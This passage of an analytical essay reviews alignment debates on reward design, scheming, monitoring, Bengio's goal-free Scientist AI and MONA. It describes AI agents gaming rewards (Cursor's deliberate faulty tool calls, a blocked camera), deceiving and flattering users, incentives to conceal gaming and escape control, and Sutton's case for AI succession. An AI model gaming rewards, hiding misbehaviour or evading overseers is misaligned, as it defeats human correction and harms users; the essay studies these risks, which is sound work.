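Developers might get warnings, such as an agent that tries to deceive them and fails. Byrnes fears that they would use the same loop to remove the visible misbehaviour and then think they had solved the problem. Products would keep improving and making money, so commercial success wouldn't show that the problem was solved.

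One commenter suggested, more hopefully, that if specification gaming gets worse as training grows, developers may have to solve it before they can build very capable agents, and the solution might then help with alignment. Agents that game their rewards write papers that look good but are wrong, and code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Byrnes answered that developers could wait before giving the reward. Someone who wants an agent to make a billion dollars can wait until the money is in the bank and has passed an audit. He also rejected the objection that human checking would remove most of the value of automation, saying that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

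His delayed reward is close to what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, so he accepts much of their case that grounded rewards will produce useful agents. He thinks the method fails if the agent becomes able to seize control of the reward, or if people can't judge the task's results even afterwards. He puts alignment research in the second group, because experts have disagreed about it for years and some of them must have found wrong arguments convincing.

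Another commenter suggested that a defender of Silver might call alignment a real but normal problem, one that researchers will be able to work through before AI can do anything catastrophic. Byrnes responded that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution at all. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't address whether researchers would have enough time. How long developers have to learn from agents' mistakes depends on how many visible mistakes agents make before they can hide any.

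### Byrnes's answer to two-level optimisation

Byrnes expected Silver and Sutton to say that his examples ignored the upper level of their design. He found their description of that level vague, so he filled in the details himself and warned that he might have misread it. In his version, the user presses a "good" or "bad" button. A small learning system inside the reward function uses these presses to set the weights on, say, 100 measured signals, which might include the user's body mass index, a company's profits and the number of likes on Facebook. The main agent then maximises the weighted total.

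He objects that choosing among reward functions helps only if some of them are safe. He has argued that a powerful agent would behave dangerously under any weighting of such signals, so the upper level can only move it from one dangerous goal to another. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". Against the footnote's reading, in which feedback is the overall reward, he repeats his earlier objection that the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

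This argument is convincing for an agent powerful enough to get its way whatever people do. If a weaker agent's rewards are weighted imperfectly, it will do something mildly bad, the user will object, and the weights will change, as Silver and Sutton say. Neither side shows how capable an agent must be before the correction fails. But the difficulty Byrnes found in the debugging loop remains in the two-level design, which runs the same loop automatically with the user in place of the developer. The agent still has to let the correction happen.

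### A year of coaching, honest and dishonest

A simple example shows when an agent would gain from preventing a correction. Suppose a health agent values the reward it will actually receive, and that it earns 10 points a week by coaching honestly or 30 by making the tracker overcount. If it makes the tracker overcount openly, the user notices, and after two weeks her feedback corrects the reward, so the agent earns 10 a week from then on. If it conceals the overcounting, it keeps earning 30.

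| Strategy | One week | Two weeks | 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 10 | 20 | 520 |
| Open gaming, corrected after two weeks | 30 | 60 | 560 |
| Concealed gaming | 30 | 60 | 1,560 |

An agent that looks only one week ahead will game the tracker but gains nothing by hiding that it does so, since open and hidden gaming both earn 30 points. The same is true at two weeks. Hidden gaming starts to earn more in the third week, and over the year it earns 1,000 points more than open gaming. So the long horizon that Silver and Sutton want for their agents also gives those agents a reason to hide their gaming.

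Correcting the reward doesn't remove the incentive to game it openly either. An agent that games for k weeks before the user stops it earns 520 + 20k points over the year, which is more than honest coaching earns for any k above zero. To deter gaming, the user would have to take points away as well as correct the reward. But penalizing the gaming she notices also gives the agent more reason to hide it.

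The agent can still benefit from gaming if its concealment is imperfect. If the user has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the gaming in any week, the gaming lasts 18.6 weeks of the year on average, and the agent's expected total is about 892 points. In practice, hiding the gaming also takes effort, and a user who discovered it might get rid of the agent, which would then lose 10 points for every remaining week.

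The assumption that the agent values future reward is disputable. Redwood Research lists several views of what training on rewards produces. A powerful AI might pursue reward for its own sake, reward might only shape a collection of situation-dependent habits, or the AI might end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode. For an assistant that starts afresh every week, that would correspond to the one-week column of the table, while an agent with a single unending stream of experience has no such limit.

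Byrnes thinks agents tend to want noticeable things that have regularly come just before the reward, rather than wanting the reward signal above all. An agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a button will probably want the button pressed, but it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire. A health agent might come to want high step counts. It would then have its own reason to hide that it was gaming the tracker, because a corrected reward would teach it to stop pursuing high counts. If it had come to want the user to be fit, it would have no reason to game the tracker. The table shows what the reward favours, which may differ from what an agent has learned to want.

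Rewarding an agent over a shorter period would reduce its incentive to conceal things. Byrnes accepts that a reward for improving the user's fitness over the next hour might prevent dangerous long-term schemes. But the agent could no longer recommend a hard month of training that pays off later, and long-term planning is one of the main attractions of the era-of-experience program.

Researchers at DeepMind have studied a compromise called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The agent pursues only immediate reward, and an overseer considers long-term effects when approving each step. This brings back the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind, and it limits the agent to what the overseer can understand, because she won't approve a good plan that she doesn't understand. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful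 AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets it.

### Punishing lies and punishing discovered lies

Byrnes's later essay on scheming extends the criticism to nearly every reward function in use. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside the agent, meaning its actions and the state of the world. Heart rates, exam results, users' reported satisfaction and the scores that graders give chatbots all fit this description.

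A reward of this kind can't penalise a lie that nobody detects, so in practice it penalises getting caught. Honesty sometimes lowers the agent's reward and successful lying never does, so training consistently favours the rule "be honest unless you can get away with lying". Byrnes expects this to grow by small steps, from flattery to manipulation, or from leaving out a minor fact to covering up a serious one. He expects the result to be an agent that acts cooperatively while it looks for a chance to escape control. An agent could reach almost any goal more easily with a copy of itself outside the laboratory, gathering money and computing power.

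He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that gets the most reward. He then considers several ways to avoid the problem.

Developers could set traps in which the agent seems able to misbehave unobserved, and punish it when it does. Byrnes thinks this would teach the agent to recognise traps. He compares the agent to a prisoner who still wants to leave after guards have caught him escaping several times, and who would go if a riot left the gates open. But the analogy assumes part of what it is meant to prove, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas the traps are meant to influence what the agent comes to want. Byrnes's better reply is that no set of traps catches everything, so some successful rule-breaking will still earn reward.

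Existing agents easily learn exceptions that earn reward. In Pac-Man, for example, they can learn that touching ghosts is bad except when the ghosts turn blue. So a preference for simple rules might not be enough to make an agent learn "follow the rules" instead of the version with an exception.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that the reward function could get smarter along with the agent, perhaps with other AI systems helping to catch misbehaviour. Byrnes grants that this might stop the agent from moving far towards serious deception. He objects that the monitors would still miss some cases, so the agent would still want to misbehave whenever it was sure of escaping notice, and the monitors might have the same problem. This objection concerns only what the agent wants. If the monitors were good enough that the agent was never sure of escaping notice, a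 user might be safe in practice, but Byrnes deliberately leaves that question aside.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. The reward function is a tiny part of the code, but it has enormous effects. If a developer rewarded AlphaZero for losing, the same algorithm would become superhuman at losing. Byrnes calls Silver and Sutton's analysis of rewards "cursory and flawed", but credits them with having a proposal, because most researchers in the field don't offer one.

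He looks to people for a better design. He believes the human brain also runs on reinforcement learning, yet most people don't betray their friends whenever they can get away with it. He thinks this is because some human rewards depend on thoughts as well as outward events. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, though nothing outside has changed. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he adds that people constantly imagine how they would look to someone they admire, and feel pride or shame as a result. This gives them a reason to behave well when nobody is watching.

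Another of his examples shows a flaw in ordinary reward functions. An animal that felt bad only when it could see a spider would learn to close its eyes, so it has to feel bad whenever it believes a spider is near. An agent whose reward falls only when it detects signs of a user's distress has the same flaw, since it could get more reward by no longer looking for them.

For an AI, a comparable reward would have to depend on the agent's internal activity and penalise, for example, a plan to mislead the user. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. A commenter pointed out that the agent might learn to think in forms that the detector doesn't recognise, so deceptive plans could go undetected just as lies can. Byrnes accepts the danger but thinks it is too early to call the problem unsolvable, because human brains seem to manage well enough. Access to the agent's thoughts doesn't by itself make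 a reward safe. Byrnes says a reward for curiosity, which also depends on the agent's internal state, makes alignment harder.

He also considers stopping the process that shapes the agent's desires before they fit the reward too closely. An agent that has learned roughly to help its user might be safer than one that has learned exactly what makes her press "good". With early stopping, though, the agent's desires would depend heavily on the order in which it learned things, and he has no solution for that. In Silver and Sutton's design, by contrast, each round of feedback brings the agent's desires closer to what the user reports, including any mistakes.

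### What happened when users and markets supplied the reward

Nobody has published a test of the full two-level design, but developers and researchers have trained language models on the reactions of real and simulated users and audiences.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The flattery was obvious, so the company acted quickly and began to withdraw the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The ratings resemble the user feedback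 in Silver and Sutton's upper level, but people rated single answers, usually before they could know whether the advice was any good.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues examined less obvious behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, and some models learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, and they learned from whole conversations rather than months of contact with one person. Even so, the result matters for the upper level of the design, because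 harm to one user in fifty would barely change an average of users' ratings.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used rewards that appear on Silver and Sutton's own list of signals, such as sales and likes. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences and measured what else changed:

| Task | Gain in the rewarded result | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
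| Winning elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Posting on social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful. A sale counts as a grounded reward because it is a consequence of the sales pitch, but it happens before the buyer has used the product. A reward that also counted returns and complaints would have penalised some of the deception. However, the audiences were themselves language models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how real customers would react. The experiment also had no upper level where someone could object and change the reward.

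Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has come closest to the proposal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes how the company trains its coding agent on the responses of real users and can release an improved version about every five hours. In a comparison between versions, users kept about 2 per cent more of the agent's edits and sent about 3 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages. The rewards are based on what happens after the agent acts, and the company revises them when they encourage the wrong behaviour. Cursor's method differs from the proposal in that it pools the responses of many users and each task is short.

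The agent also found ways to game the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to avoid a bad score by making a faulty call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making far fewer edits and changed the reward. Byrnes's debugging loop worked as it should here, but the agent made no apparent effort to hide what it was doing. If it had gamed the reward without changing how many edits it made, that measurement would not have revealed the problem.

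## Is the lack of goals a safety property, and which part of it protects?

Silver and Sutton want rewards that users can correct, and Byrnes wants rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, instead proposes a goal-free AI that would predict and explain without pursuing rewards or outcomes in the world. He considers the lack of goals, which Sutton counts as a defect, to be the main safety feature.

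When people say that language models lack goals, they may have any of five properties in mind. These affect Carlsmith's conditions for scheming differently:

| Property | Effect on the conditions for scheming | Do language models of 2026 have it? | Would an experiential agent lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward effects on the world | Removes the pressure to acquire a goal | Only in pretraining | Yes, by design |
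| No aims carried past an episode | Blocks the long-range goal | Mostly; o3's behaviour when a high score would block its deployment is a possible exception | Yes, because its one episode never ends |
| Weights fixed in use | Blocks none, but keeps goals and skills as they were when tested | Mostly; Cursor updates its coding agent every few hours | Yes, by design |
| Behaviour drawn from human text | Makes it less likely that good behaviour is a ploy | Partly; reinforcement learning dilutes it | Entirely if it starts from nothing, partly if it starts from a language model |
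| Reasoning in human language | Blocks none, but lets people read a plan | Largely, though the text may leave things out | Probably, since Silver and Sutton expect it to find better mediums |

Fixed weights can even help a schemer. Carlsmith's schemer behaves well so that training will leave its goal alone, and once the developer freezes the weights, training can no longer change that goal. A lifelong learner's weights are never frozen, but this also means that a safety test in March is weak evidence of what the same agent will want in September. Sutton told Patel about a related danger. If copies of an agent studied different subjects and then pooled what they learned, an agent that absorbed a copy's knowledge of Indonesia might also absorb "hidden goals."

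Readable reasoning helps people find out that an agent is scheming, though it doesn't stop the agent from doing so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had written down their reasons, so METR and Redwood Research could investigate why they did it.

None of the five properties blocks situational awareness. Researchers at LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, disturbed the internal activity of open language models while the models read a particular sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they also learned to distinguish added noise from dropout, the random masking of activity that some developers use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training, regardless of the text it is reading.

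### How Scientist AI works

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control of it. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, restricts its actions to giving probabilities, and aims to remove goal-directedness altogether.

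They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its designers artificially gave one class twice the weight of another.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what caused the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories:

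P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose fish are dying in a river below a factory, and the system gives a probability of 0.7 to pollution as the cause and 0.3 to a disease. Closing the factory would give the fish a 0.9 probability of recovering if the cause is pollution and 0.2 if it is disease. The overall probability of recovery after closure is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A system that wanted the factory closed might report 0.9, but 0.69 is the only best answer under the training objective.

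Scientist AI also treats text differently, which is supposed to let it learn how people lie without learning to lie itself. If the factory's owner writes that the water is clean, the data records only that the owner wrote this. Whether the water is clean is a separate question, and the owner's interest in lying is one possible explanation for the statement. An ordinary language model continuing a letter from the owner would probably write that the water is clean.

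Bengio and colleagues add three safeguards. The system keeps no memory between questions, and users can ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, much as Hubinger and colleagues suggested. The system should also reject questions that assume something impossible, because they have no single correct answer and a hidden aim could influence which one it gives.

They also argue that theories with a hidden agenda are unlikely because longer theories start with lower probabilities. Ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. This penalty is weak protection by itself, since a theory that explained the data ten bits better would fully offset it. So they also argue that an agenda would make predictions worse, by complicating the theory and using up computation.

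### What the 2026 safety case proves

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a formal argument. Its central requirement, consequence invariance, is that nothing in training may reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. The rule applies to developers' choices as well as gradient updates, so a company may not choose between saved versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. This rules out the kind of selection that exposed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

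The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. If several forecasts would each make themselves true, as with the shaky bank, a separate program chooses among them by a rule that people can inspect. It might choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that would presumably be the forecast that keeps it open.

Their main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

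P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by their training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm to 100 healthy users would require the predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

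The example is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one network makes all 10,000 judgements. If it had learned to approve whatever served its plan, it would make all the errors together, so the real share could be vastly larger. Bengio and colleagues reply that even such a network would be rare among those with the same loss, and that training gives no signal towards it. Their reply is plausible, but they concede that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

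LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The theorem gives developers a precise reason to keep consequences out of training, but they can't yet tell from it how much safer this makes a model.

### Why Byrnes trusts imitation more than Bengio does

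Bengio wants a predictor to treat human text only as evidence because he thinks a model that imitates people may also acquire drives such as self-preservation. Byrnes thinks imitation is the main reason language models have seemed decent.

*Foom & Doom 2* argues that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the network more likely to write "a" in that context, and the network doesn't have to want to imitate anyone. People imitate each other less directly. Someone may want to try skateboarding after seeing a person they admire take it up, but may be put off if they despise the skateboarder.

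Most kind people are not planning a betrayal, so a model that copies human kindness will usually copy genuine kindness. Byrnes therefore accepts that a chatbot's pleasant behaviour is some evidence that it isn't scheming. He doesn't accept this for an agent trained only by reinforcement learning, because it could understand people without wanting to behave as they do.

How much of this protection remains depends on how much of a model's behaviour still comes from text. Byrnes puts the share of its abilities at 99 per cent and illustrates this with admittedly made-up odds of solving a hard mathematics problem:

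| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After human feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable results | 30% |

Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings, or 95 per cent. But the last 5 per cent turns a model that nearly always fails into one that people can use, and a small change in behaviour might be enough to make a model dangerous.

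Byrnes also describes how later training could gradually remove the protection. Suppose that after pretraining 45 per cent of a model's behaviour is reliably nice, 5 per cent is nice until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and 50 per cent is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes the third kind but can't separate the first two, so both double, to 90 and 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning on results then rewards whatever succeeds, and Byrnes expects this to favour the treacherous kind. Better training environments might slow the change, but he doesn't know whether they could stop it.

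The Hugging Face incident fits this picture fairly well. A few agents held back, as a decent person might have, but hundreds joined the attack.

Byrnes and Bengio can both be right about human text, since it contains ordinary decency as well as stories about machines that deceive their makers. But the protection Byrnes describes comes from human-like goals and habits, not from a lack of goals. A model could keep those goals and habits while it pursued a task. Silver's company plans to do without pre-training, so its agents would start without them.

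### A predictor in a loop with tools

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. It takes a short program that repeats these steps:

1. Ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next, given everything observed so far.
2. Carry out the answer with tools such as a browser or an email account.
3. Add the result to the record and ask again.

The question gives the combined system a goal, the record gives it a memory, and it has the means to act, even though the predictor has not changed. The same program works with a language model fresh from pretraining, from which it can sample what a person with that goal would write.

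The loop also turns a predicted character's deceptions into actions. If the goal is to earn as much as possible this year, and a very capable trader would mislead an auditor, the system misleads the auditor. Bengio and colleagues accept that requests for plans could bring back dangerous subgoals, even without a reward function.

Some protection remains because the goal is written in the program, where its owner can read and change it. The predictor gives the same kind of answer whether or not the loop continues, so nothing in the predictor itself would lead it to resist being stopped. However, the loop might carry out a plan that includes steps to prevent a shutdown if the user's goal required them.

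Scientist AI's designers would therefore have another copy of the predictor estimate the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. They note that this guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. Small risks can also accumulate. If each action has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a guardrail with a 1 per cent threshold lets them all through, and after 1,000 actions the chance of a disaster is 63 per cent. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues separately require that the total risk stay acceptable. Their theorem doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, which LawZero is now researching.

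The lack of goals also doesn't protect against misuse. A malicious user can leave out the guardrail or write a loop with a harmful goal. A predictor without preferences would help a poisoner as readily as a doctor, whereas a chatbot trained to be a decent assistant may refuse to help the poisoner. Against misuse, having no goals is therefore worse than having good ones. The 2025 paper says that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical safeguards.

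### Honesty without a stake in the truth

A related objection is that a system that cares about nothing doesn't care about honesty. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its data, its prior beliefs and its model, and not on what the answers would achieve. By that definition, a thermometer is honest even though it has no interest in telling the truth, because it has no interest in lying.

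This is a good answer for a predictor trained to estimate facts but a poor one for an ordinary pretrained language model, which predicts what someone would write, and that person may be lying. Lack of goals therefore supports honesty only when combined with Bengio's other idea, separating facts from claims.

Even then, the system would not volunteer important information, as people expect an honest adviser to do. A patient might ask whether a drug will lower her blood pressure and be told, accurately, that the chance is 95 per cent. A doctor who cared about her would add that the drug is dangerous with the medicine she already takes, but a predictor that only answers questions would leave this out unless she asked. A developer could write a program to ask about such dangers automatically, but it would cover only the dangers somebody had thought of.

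A lack of goals also doesn't guarantee that a network reports everything it has learned. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to break its longer reasoning into statements in ordinary language, each with a probability, so that people can check it. They concede that the network might also hold beliefs that it can't express in such statements.

### Sutton's case for goals and for succession

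Sutton told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", so he would see Scientist AI as leaving out the most important part. But in the same interview he described a kind of learning that needs no goal, in which a system predicts what will happen and gets ground truth by seeing what does. The world model in his own four-part agent learns mainly this way, not from reward. Scientist AI is roughly that agent without its policy and value function. Sutton could still object that it would do nothing by itself, but by his own account its predictions could be right or wrong.

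Sutton also doesn't share the assumption that people must stay in control. He thinks that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed present-day humanity, and he gives four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level but will go on to superintelligence.
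4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton encourages people to feel good about this. In his view, understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, and would begin a new stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life. Unlike living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, designed minds could understand and improve their own design. People can choose to see these minds as their offspring and take pride in them, or to be horrified. Sutton is open to change because he thinks the world is in a bad state, and he points out that most people already have little influence over it.

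Patel accepts all four steps without sharing Sutton's comfort in them. He says that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He adds that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and someone unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change to expect. He suggests treating AI the way parents treat their children, trying to teach them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but not planning their careers.

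Sutton asked in reply whether there are any universal values that everyone could teach. He agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled and thought working towards local goals was better than trying to control the whole future. He also said it was very important that change be voluntary. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes writes that Sutton denies hoping for human extinction, and that he considers Sutton mistaken, not malicious.

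Sutton's fourth step assumes that the most intelligent beings will want things. This follows if intelligence requires goals, as he believes. If a system can be highly intelligent without goals, intelligence alone wouldn't lead it to gather power, though its owners might use it to do so. A handover that an AI obtained by scheming would also fail Sutton's condition that people agree to it freely, because they can't do so when the AI has deceived them about what it wants. So even someone who welcomes succession has a reason to care whether the successors are honest.

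### Learning from outcomes without long-range goals

Some designs try to keep part of the protection while letting the system learn from what happens. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, Scientist AI suggests the experiments that would best distinguish between its theories, people carry them out, and the results go into the data for the next round. The system learns from consequences, as Sutton wants, but nobody rewards it for causing them. Choosing experiments could still bring back a goal, because a system that seeks informative results might tamper with their source. Bengio and colleagues would prevent this by excluding tampering from the experiments it may consider.

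MONA, the DeepMind method that combines immediate reward with an overseer's approval of each step, lets the system act. The overseer judges each step before anyone has seen its consequences.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the method in three environments. In one, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If its code always passes trivial tests but passes demanding ones 60 per cent of the time, ordinary reinforcement learning gives trivial tests an average reward of 1 and demanding ones 0.6, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the code's later success doesn't affect the reward for the tests. An overseer who reads them might instead give the demanding ones 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.3. If the overseer couldn't tell them apart, both would get the same score, and training wouldn't favour the trivial ones.

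In another environment, a model summarises a loan application, then makes a decision based on the summary. With ordinary training, it learned to hide a sensitive fact in the summary, even though it wasn't supposed to use that fact. In the last environment, an agent on a small grid pushes boxes into a hole, and a camera is meant to make it stop after one box. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more. In all three cases, ordinary training produced more of the measured reward, but MONA came closer to what the designers wanted. The tasks were simple, and those with language models had only two steps, so they show that the method can work but provide little evidence about month-long projects.

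The drawback, as Byrnes objects, is that the overseer's understanding limits the agent. If a grandmaster had to approve each move, AlphaZero would learn sacrifices that the grandmaster recognised as promising, but not those whose point only became clear twenty moves later. The agent loses more where the best plans look wrong to people than where people judge plans well.

This cost is hard to separate from the benefit. An agent with a value function reinforces an action according to

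r + γV(s′)

where V is an estimate learned from outcomes. MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval, A:

r + A

If a company trained a network to supply the approval, A, and kept correcting it according to how projects turned out, A would gradually become a value function. The agent could then discover surprising strategies again, including deceptive ones. So the protection depends on basing approval on someone's understanding of the plan rather than on a record of what has worked.

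A developer could also choose a horizon between one step and a lifetime. With a two-week horizon, the health agent that games its tracker would have had no reason to hide the gaming, so the user could have corrected it. The agent could still recommend a hard month of training if a human coach understood the plan and approved each step.

But Krueger and colleagues found with Q-learning that setting a short horizon doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Selection among agents could also favor far-sighted ones. If developers trained many agents with MONA and kept those whose projects had turned out best a year later, they would again be rewarding long-range effects.

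## Would competition drive out AI systems that have no goals of their own?

Scientist AI and MONA both give up some ability in exchange for safety, and a company that makes this trade has to compete with others that don't. Suppose two companies sell software that handles complaints for online shops. One product recommends a response, such as a refund, and a shop employee carries it out. The other sends the refund itself. If most shops prefer the product that acts, the company that sells recommendations may fail no matter how safe its software is.

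### From Google Maps to agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that only makes recommendations. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Google Maps doesn't maximise anything through the driver's choice, so tricking anyone would serve no purpose.

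Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both start by calculating from existing data which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could usually separate the calculating from the acting, so they could build a very intelligent tool by leaving out the instruction to act.

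Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to overtake their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about how to make an agent safe, so the right response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. But if tools need to be protected from competition with unsafe agents, their safety alone won't keep them in use.

*Tools want to become agents* raises a different worry. If someone asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, the best plan may be to let the AI act, since it is one of those resources.

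In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued against relying on tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People want results, he wrote, and advice is only a substitute. A driver wants to arrive, not to know the best route. He also expected agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. Tools would therefore lose to agents both as products and as thinkers. The argument has three premises:

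1. Agents are more capable than tools.
2. Buyers want systems that act by themselves.
3. No developer can hold back alone, because its rivals would overtake it.

Gwern accepts that laws or the fear of disaster may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away. He also links to Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which forecasts that specialised tools will win in the market despite the benefits of agency.

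### Are agents more capable?

Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, which makes it a tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which kind will do better on a given budget. It also doesn't cover safety, since an agent that answers questions perfectly might still have a reason to lie.

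His argument about learning has more substance. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a glue fails, between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. Testing random temperatures would take roughly a thousand tests, but always testing the middle of the remaining range would take only ten, because each test halves the range.

But a system that picks the next temperature needs no goal beyond an accurate answer. The same is true of many of the "actions" in Gwern's essay, such as a network's choice of which parts of its input to attend to, which today's language models make all the time. Fewer of the actions require a goal in the outside world. AlphaGo's moves are an example, because it first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing to win. The argument is therefore stronger for letting a system make decisions while it learns than for giving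 it outcomes to pursue.

Silver and Sutton's program goes further than Gwern's premise, since it implies that agents learning mainly from experience will overtake language models. So far such agents have won mainly in closed domains such as Go and chess. Neither Ineffable Intelligence nor Oak Lab appears to have published results from an agent that learns over a long stream of experience.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning have improved on a test that ought to favour experiential agents. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to explore to learn what each action does and how to win. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports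 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The scores aren't comparable with those of models that lacked such help, but they suggest that a model can learn a short, unfamiliar game from its own experience largely by keeping good track of it. They don't show that notes would be enough for years of learning.

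The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since September. No experiential agent appears to have a comparable score, so the index shows how fast language models are improving but not how far ahead of such agents they are.

Silver and Sutton's strongest argument was that human data doesn't contain theorems that no one has thought of yet. Language models now seem able to get past that limit in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis by late November 2026. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A person took part, though, and because a computer can check the proof, the result is weak evidence of what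 models can do in fields where nobody can score an answer quickly.

These results support a modest version of Gwern's first premise. Reinforcement learning makes a pretrained model much better at finishing tasks, even though pretraining supplies most of its knowledge. Nobody appears to have compared an agent with a goal-free AI built using the same computing power, so the size of the advantage is unknown. For now, the commercial pressure on goal-free AI comes from language models that companies are making steadily more agentic through further reinforcement learning and browser access, neither of which requires a new kind of agent.

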